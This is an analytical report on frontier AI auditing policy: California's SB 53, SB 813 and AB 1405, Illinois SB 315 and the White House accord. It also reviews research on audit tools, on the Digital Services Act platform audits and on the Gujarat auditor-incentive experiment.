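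In a June 2026 order, the federal government also invited companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licences.

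### The expert advice behind California's laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In its June 2025 report, the group argued for evidence-based rules and put most weight on transparency.

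California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites the experts' recommendations as the basis for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied to large frontier developers since January 2026.

| What the experts favoured | What became law |
|---|---|
| Openness about safety practices | SB 53: developers must publish a safety framework |
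| Reports of serious incidents | SB 53: developers must report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Protection for whistleblowers | SB 53: developers may not punish staff who report serious risks |
| Assessment by third parties | SB 53: developers must say how far outside evaluators were involved. Two 2026 laws regulate auditors, but no California law requires developers to hire one |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith | Not in SB 53 or the 2026 laws |

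The experts' advice on openness therefore became law within months, while their advice on outside scrutiny has only partly done so.

The 2026 laws also have other origins. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit, as the source of the bill on independent verification. Bri Treece of Fathom was one of Brundage's co-authors. The bill's approach resembles the "regulatory markets" that Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019, in which governments would license private regulators and companies would choose one and pay it. The other bill, AB 1405, dates from 2025, so *Frontier AI Auditing* can't have inspired it, though the two have much in common.

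### SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organisation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors that show they can assess the risks of an AI system. Academic institutions, non-profits and companies can all apply, so a university could become an officially recognised verifier.

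Hiring a verifier is voluntary under SB 813, and the main incentive to do so is legal. If a person sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer could use the audit to help show that it took reasonable precautions, but a court could still find against the developer.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law instead assigns the work to an existing agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The change probably made the law cheaper to run, but it also removed the closest thing in the bill to the specialist "auditor of auditors" that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends.

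From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they sell or conduct a "covered" audit, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that tests the retailer's refund agent for an insurer would not need to register, unless it was also checking compliance with a California law.

Registered auditors may not review their own work or accept a job with the auditee during an audit. They must wait 12 months before assigning anyone who had a significant role in the same subject matter at the auditee. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining an auditee within a year of finishing an audit. The enacted law lets them negotiate a job as soon as the audit ends, which gives auditors who want one a reason to stay on good terms with the auditee. *Frontier AI Auditing*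 recommends a waiting period for moves in both directions.

The law requires each audit report to describe what the auditor could not examine, including gaps in access. This is one of its most useful clauses, since it would expose a company that withheld data, as software vendors did in New York. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

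Licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and reporting by following their profession's standards. If they break the law, the agency refers them to the state's accountancy board. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, already has a commercial interest in this field because it has launched a joint service with AIUC that combines security examinations with the AIUC-1 certificate.

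The governor's order of 18 September requires the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, and to open the registry and start registering auditors by 1 December 2027. The laws had allowed it until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria and until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. The order doesn't bring forward the ban on unregistered audits, so auditors will have 13 months to register before it takes effect. Published guides give different dates for the registry's opening, and a law firm's summary on Mondaq gives both 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027.

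The same order points towards the compulsory audits that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It directed the agency to recommend by 16 November whether the state could require large developers to host verifiers inside their laboratories for periodic audits. Other options were independent verification of the documents that SB 53 requires, and a "kill switch" for frontier models that verifiers would test regularly. These are proposals, and most would need new legislation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) was published five days after the order.

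### Illinois and the White House accord

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, explains that companies must follow their own safety frameworks and that a third party reports on whether they do. An auditor can catch a developer that breaks its commitments, but a developer with a vague framework can easily comply. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months.

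The federal measure is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company would have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

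Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the signing of the accord but did not sign it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for their controls. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then wait a year for the first report.

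The wording has also shifted. The accord calls for an outsider to assess whether the company's safeguards work. In the December statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is normally one of the company's own safeguards, so an auditor that did it would be assessing its own work, which California's law forbids for covered audits.

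| Measure | Who has to act | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Binding |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Registration and independence from January 2029 | Binding |
| California SB 813 | The state agency | Criteria for designated verifiers | Binding on the agency, voluntary for auditors and developers |
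| Executive Order N-9-26 | The state agency | Earlier deadlines, and advice on stronger laws | An instruction that outsiders can't enforce in court |
| White House accord | Six companies | An external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
| June 2026 federal order | Frontier developers | Models for government testing before release | Voluntary |

### Objections and replies

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the Chamber's representative argued that AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its point is sound. The law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

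Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that businesses could not function without audited financial statements and that the bill was a good first step. The comparison is a little generous, since financial auditors check accounts against rules that accountants had already written. A better reply is that the registry could help produce standards. Every registered auditor must submit its operating procedure and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency will publish this information, except for trade secrets, and researchers could then compare the methods and test the claims.

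Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, makes a similar complaint about the White House accord in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She points out that it doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells AI assurance and already holds the kind of accreditation she suggests, which gives her a commercial reason to want entry requirements for auditors. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. It leaves the signatories to develop standards together, so the companies being audited will write much of what their auditors check.

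A shortage of qualified auditors may be the more immediate problem. Six companies now want auditors within the same month, and few organisations have experience with unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that smaller organisations subcontract or form consortia. AB 1405 permits this by requiring an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would worsen the shortage, since many people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for a frontier developer. California's 12-month limit is a sensible compromise because it applies only to the former employer and the person's own area of work.

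Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in every state. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said developers could not seek "50 different approvals from 50 different states". The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). Ya Libnan reports more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, 24 per cent more than a year earlier.

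Most of those bills don't concern audits, and so far only Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo one. SB 813 also directs the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing standards and accept reports written for similar purposes. The law firm on Mondaq warns that this will not be automatic and that companies will still need to check for gaps. The complaint would become much stronger if several states copied Illinois with slightly different requirements. Developers don't seem too worried yet, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the two California laws and Anthropic has backed the tougher Massachusetts bill.

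The most serious objection is that developers can choose and pay their own auditors. SB 813 allows verifiers to charge market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, and AB 1405 says that reasonable pay does not by itself compromise independence. These rules prevent bribery, but auditors still want to keep their clients, which was already a problem in New York. Because there are so few frontier developers, losing one client could cost a specialist firm much of its income. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

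Government inspectors would avoid this problem, but the paper argues that governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with the technology. It argues instead for private auditors under public supervision, with standard contract terms and an urgent search for other ways to pay them. The Gujarat experiment suggests one way, in which developers could pay into a common fund and California's agency could assign each a designated verifier. Random assignment would be hard while so few verifiers understand frontier models, so the agency might have to match verifiers to developers by expertise and rotate them every few years.

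## Researchers as a check on assurance providers

Accreditation bodies examine some certifiers, and California plans to register some auditors, but nobody routinely checks the work of most firms that sell AI assurance. A few researchers have begun to do so by studying the tools auditors use, the reports they publish and what happens when clients choose their own auditors. Many of their findings are unflattering, and some concern academic audits.

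### The tools auditors use

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied which tools auditors have and whether those tools help. Between August 2022 and September 2023 they collected 390 tools, from software to checklists, and sorted them by audit stage. They also interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies. They recruited interviewees through their own contacts and searched for tools in English, so their results mainly describe North America and Europe.

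| Stage of an audit | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Setting standards, for example with principles or checklists | 184 |
| Measuring a system's performance | 116 |
| Finding harms to investigate | 43 |
| Collecting data without the operator's help | 42 |
| Campaigning for change after the audit | 13 |
| Getting data or access through the operator | 12 |
| Presenting the results | 2 |

Someone testing the triage tool would find plenty of software for calculating miss rates, but little help with getting the patient records or persuading the vendor to fix a fault. A government auditor said that 90 per cent of the work was finding out what the tables and columns meant and what to calculate from them. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed for that job.

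Commercial companies built nine of the 12 access tools, so the organisations under examination often decide what an auditor can see. One campaigner complained that companies mostly admit people who will speak well of the product. Some interviewees also distrusted the measuring tools, and an auditor at a start-up was "still not convinced of the validity" of some of the methods. The researchers cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, in which 62 per cent used existing tools but only 7 per cent followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

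Government endorsement doesn't guarantee that a tool is sound. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum report, examined guides, questionnaires, scoring systems and software that governments and international bodies publish for managing AI. It is the source of the 38 per cent figure that DSIT quoted for tools with problematic measures. The report reviewed only 18 tools, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, so the figure represents seven. Those seven include guides that only mention a flawed measure as well as software that calculates one.

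IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* attributes the faults to tools that didn't suit the purpose, hadn't been vetted properly or came with no explanation of how they worked. VentureBeat adds that Microsoft, IBM and Google, which build many of the systems being tested, had developed or distributed some of the tools. Kaye and Dixon warn that bad tools create false confidence. A small assurance firm could reasonably assume that a government had checked a measure before recommending it.

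Even a sound tool leaves some decisions to its user. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools* describes officials in Chile who used a government template for buying AI and were unsure how to weigh a supplier's price against the risk of discrimination.

### Which audits lead to change

Birhane and colleagues, the five researchers who studied the tools, also wrote the review of 341 academic audits discussed earlier. They compared those audits with the work of journalists, campaigners, government agencies, law firms, consultancies and companies, and judged journalism the most effective. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup, two American non-profit newsrooms, helped end the use of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich urban patients. It also preceded a legal settlement that made Facebook stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements.

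The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics because it sets hundreds of ordinary conference papers against two of the best-known newsrooms in the field. A fairer test would also count the newspaper investigations that nobody acted on. Academic work can also take years to have an effect, and the latest papers in the sample date from 2022.

The main difficulty with commercial audits is that outsiders can't see the results. Birhane and colleagues looked at three consultancies and found little public evidence of what their audits had changed. The clearest case was HireVue, a hiring software company that commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and decided what the audit would cover. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, and the complaint probably did more than the audit to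 bring them about. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The platforms publish a version of each report, which gives researchers a rare chance to see how commercial auditors reach their conclusions. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked three of the platforms' duties in four first-round reports, which total about 180 pages and cover August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

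| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show no advertisements based on profiling to users known to be minors | Reported that the platform classified ages with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the European Commission was investigating |
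| Target no advertisements with sensitive data, such as health or politics | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on a contract that assigned responsibility for the data | Tested a filter that blocked certain keywords |

KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted it lacked evidence, while EY gave YouTube positive ones even though EY's report included no figures to support its claim about age. A reader who compared only the conclusions might think TikTok was the worse platform, when KPMG may simply have been more candid.

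The researchers read only the public versions, so EY's figures could be in a confidential annex. They also treat the near-identical reports on Facebook and Instagram as a sign of shallow work, although two services from one company may share many systems. Even so, the reports are hard to compare, because EY used different methods to assess the same duty on YouTube and on Meta's platforms.

Solarova and colleagues blame the audit method, which accountants designed for things that stay the same. Auditors inspect documents, interview staff and check settings, usually at a single point in time, but a recommendation system keeps learning from new data. Documents can also be wrong. In an earlier study they cite, TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never posted a comment.

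They propose adding tests with simulated users. To test compliance with the duty to minors, researchers would create one set of accounts aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25, with the same interests. Software would run each account for up to an hour a day over 20 days and count the advertisements that matched its interests. If the minors' accounts did not see significantly fewer of these than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

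This rule is flawed because its result depends on how many advertisements are sampled. Suppose 12 of 40 advertisements shown to adults match their interests, compared with 6 of 40 shown to minors. The rate for minors is half as high, but the difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level, so the platform would fail. With 400 advertisements per group and the same rates, it would pass easily. The test needs a minimum sample size and a stated acceptable gap. It also has to allow for advertisements that match the video on screen, which a platform can choose without profiling anyone.

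Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests with simulated users cover only a small part of what users do and are difficult to repeat. The tests also do not assess a platform's security or internal governance. The researchers therefore recommend using simulated users to supplement conventional audits.

### Commercial and research-led audits

Before any of these reports appeared, Terzis and colleagues predicted that audits under European and British platform laws would differ sharply from academic audits, in which outsiders choose the questions. The new laws gave professional firms the main auditing role, and the EU audit rules expressly allow a platform to hire the firm that already audits its accounts. That favours the Big Four accountancy firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

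Terzis and colleagues' main objection is that the platform proposes the benchmarks for its own audit. An auditor who thinks a benchmark could be better can conclude "positive with comments", so the platform still gets a positive result. The auditor must also give reasonable assurance, which suits repeatable checks better than open questions, such as a platform's effect on elections. If a question is too difficult, the law lets the auditor leave it out and explain why. Terzis and colleagues expected firms to do this often, and asked whether PwC or EY would think twice before criticising Meta or Google.

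The first reports support part of this. By accepting users' stated ages, EY set a test that Meta could hardly fail. The exit clause mattered less than expected, at least for the three duties in the table. KPMG withheld an opinion on minors because of an official investigation, not because the question was too hard. Positive conclusions with little visible evidence were the bigger problem. KPMG also published negative conclusions about a paying client, so auditors do not always approve the companies that pay them. Google had warned that auditors would apply the standard of reasonable assurance inconsistently in such a new field, and the reports suggest it was right.

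The research-led model also looks weaker on close inspection. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for their August 2026 review and kept the 58 on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system works with other systems and the people around it. Nearly three-quarters described internal audits, and more than half never used the word "auditor" for anyone involved. Together, the documents named 33 qualities to assess. One audit of software that classifies skin cancers was described as covering the system but measured only the model. The databases searched favour academic work and the search ended in 2024, so the review is better evidence about researchers' proposals than about current commercial practice.

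Most of those proposals are further from the ideal of an independent outsider than an EY audit is. *Gender Shades* came closer to that ideal, but researchers often move on when a project ends, whereas commercial firms return every year. The firms can also examine things that no simulated user would reveal, such as whether a platform's staff handle complaints as its policy requires. Many of the auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted more standardised methods, which large firms are good at supplying.

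Standardisation therefore seems less harmful than losing control over the questions. A firm could use the same procedure on every platform and still audit platforms rigorously if someone else chose the benchmarks. Terzis and colleagues propose a more modest change, in which regulators would require auditors to list the documents that a client refused to show them. California has since adopted a similar rule for audits that check compliance with state law.

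### When the auditee pays

The platforms' auditors usually take their fees from the organisations they examine, as do New York's bias auditors and ISO certifiers. The best evidence on how this affects auditors' honesty comes from the Gujarat experiment mentioned earlier. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions.

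Some factories could buy an audit report for about $200. That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them. The existing rules nevertheless looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence.

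The researchers randomly selected half of the factories in each region and assigned auditors to them at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the full cost of the work and a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning, and auditors knew there was a 20 per cent chance of a check. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

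Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The reform cut this to about 6 per cent. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives mattered and not just the choice of auditor. The factories in the reformed group then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories cut theirs most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

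Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they have weaker evidence that pay for accuracy helped. A law that copied only the central fund might achieve much less. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy in AI assurance. A second firm could replay the refund agent's 300 test conversations on a saved copy of the same version. It could also recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios, but it would have to draw its own sample of records to notice if the client had picked flattering ones. No instrument can measure whether a company's governance is adequate, so two honest auditors could disagree.

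Small firms would also be harder to deter. If each audit has a 20 per cent chance of being checked, a team that falsifies all 15 of its audits has a 3.5 per cent chance of avoiding every check (0.8 to the power of 15). An AI audit firm that did the same with five clients would avoid every check about a third of the time, and one whose only client was a frontier developer would do so four times in five. To deter the five-client firm as strongly as the 15-audit team, a regulator would have to check nearly half of its audits.

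Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because a bad audit report could lead to a fine or closure. New York's hiring law attaches no penalty to a poor impact ratio, so a similar reform there would probably make the published figures more accurate without helping applicants as much.

### Academics and company money

Academics can have the same conflict of interest. Birhane and colleagues found that many prominent academic audits were joint work with large technology companies, usually on the companies' own systems, and rarely called for wider change. Such partnerships can still be useful. One study with co-authors at a large technology company may have contributed to tighter limits on the data that apps in Google's Play Store can collect. But Birhane and colleagues don't compare company-funded studies with independent studies of the same systems, so their review can't show how much company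 funding affects the findings. In medicine, where researchers have made such comparisons, trials sponsored by manufacturers reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials.

Unlike most commercial auditors, academics can publish their data and code for others to rerun. Rerunning a study provides a check like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but only if someone does it, and it can't show which studies were never carried out. Factories in Gujarat had to be audited, whereas an AI company can fund a different professor. The most likely harm is therefore that researchers who depend on a company for money, computing power or access avoid questions it would dislike. A shared fund whose grants companies could not influence would reduce that pressure, as would contracts that guarantee the right to publish.

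Researchers who study assurers have interests too. Solarova and colleagues recommend more use of a method that some of them specialise in. Ojewale and colleagues' paper has five authors, two of whom gave the Mozilla Foundation as an affiliation, and its examples of useful tools include a Mozilla project. Neither fact invalidates the findings, which readers can check against public documents and a public database.

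### What outside researchers need

Independent researchers usually lack the bargaining power that lets contracted auditors negotiate access to a system. The Digital Services Act gives some of them a legal right to data. A researcher at a research organisation applies to study a particular risk, such as the spread of illegal content. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, vets the application and sends the platform a request. The platform must supply the data or offer an effective alternative.

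The scheme's detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, just over a year ago. The European Commission has also enforced a related duty. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

The right covers only the largest platforms and search engines, so it would not help anyone study the triage tool. Journalists without a research post don't qualify, although newsrooms produced the most effective audits in Birhane and colleagues' comparison. Terzis and colleagues note that it is unclear whether access extends to the systems behind the data. The platform also learns what the researcher is looking for. Britain's Online Safety Act created no equivalent right, though in 2025 Parliament gave ministers the power to create one.

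A journalist interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues would rather have legal protection than official access, because platforms forced to open their data had always found ways to prevent real scrutiny. Researchers who collect data themselves often break a platform's terms of service, for instance by using fake accounts. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data volunteered by users. It suggested that a Federal Trade Commission privacy order required this, but backed away from that claim when the Commission said it was inaccurate.

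The main legal concern for researchers in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes "unauthorised" access to a computer a crime and has no clear exemption for research in the public interest. The risk has fallen somewhat since the Supreme Court read the Act more narrowly in 2021 and the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a test for racial bias may not count as security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. California's recent AI laws don't protect good-faith testing of models either.

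Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, but Ojewale and colleagues point out that such databases mostly record harm that has already happened, often second-hand, and may not explain the cause. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers in force since January 2026, provides for both companies and members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the state. That route is meant for disasters and near-disasters, so a biased hiring tool would not qualify. Under the Digital Services Act, approved "trusted flaggers" get priority when they report illegal content but have no power to examine the algorithm that spread it.

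Most other reports go to the company that made the system. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies that had asked users to help find harmful behaviour. The interviewees valued these reports because they revealed blind spots and helped them argue for fixes, but they met resistance from colleagues worried about bad publicity, privacy and legal risk. Counting votes also caused problems, because when most users see nothing wrong with an answer, a company may dismiss the few who do, and those few may be the people the system treats badly.

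Researchers' reports of problems with an AI system seldom reach its assurance provider. Suppose a researcher finds that an AI refund agent refuses customers with foreign names more often than others. If the agent's maker holds an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certifier has to look into a complaint about the maker. A firm that tested the agent under a private contract normally has no such duty, and the maker can keep showing customers that firm's report.
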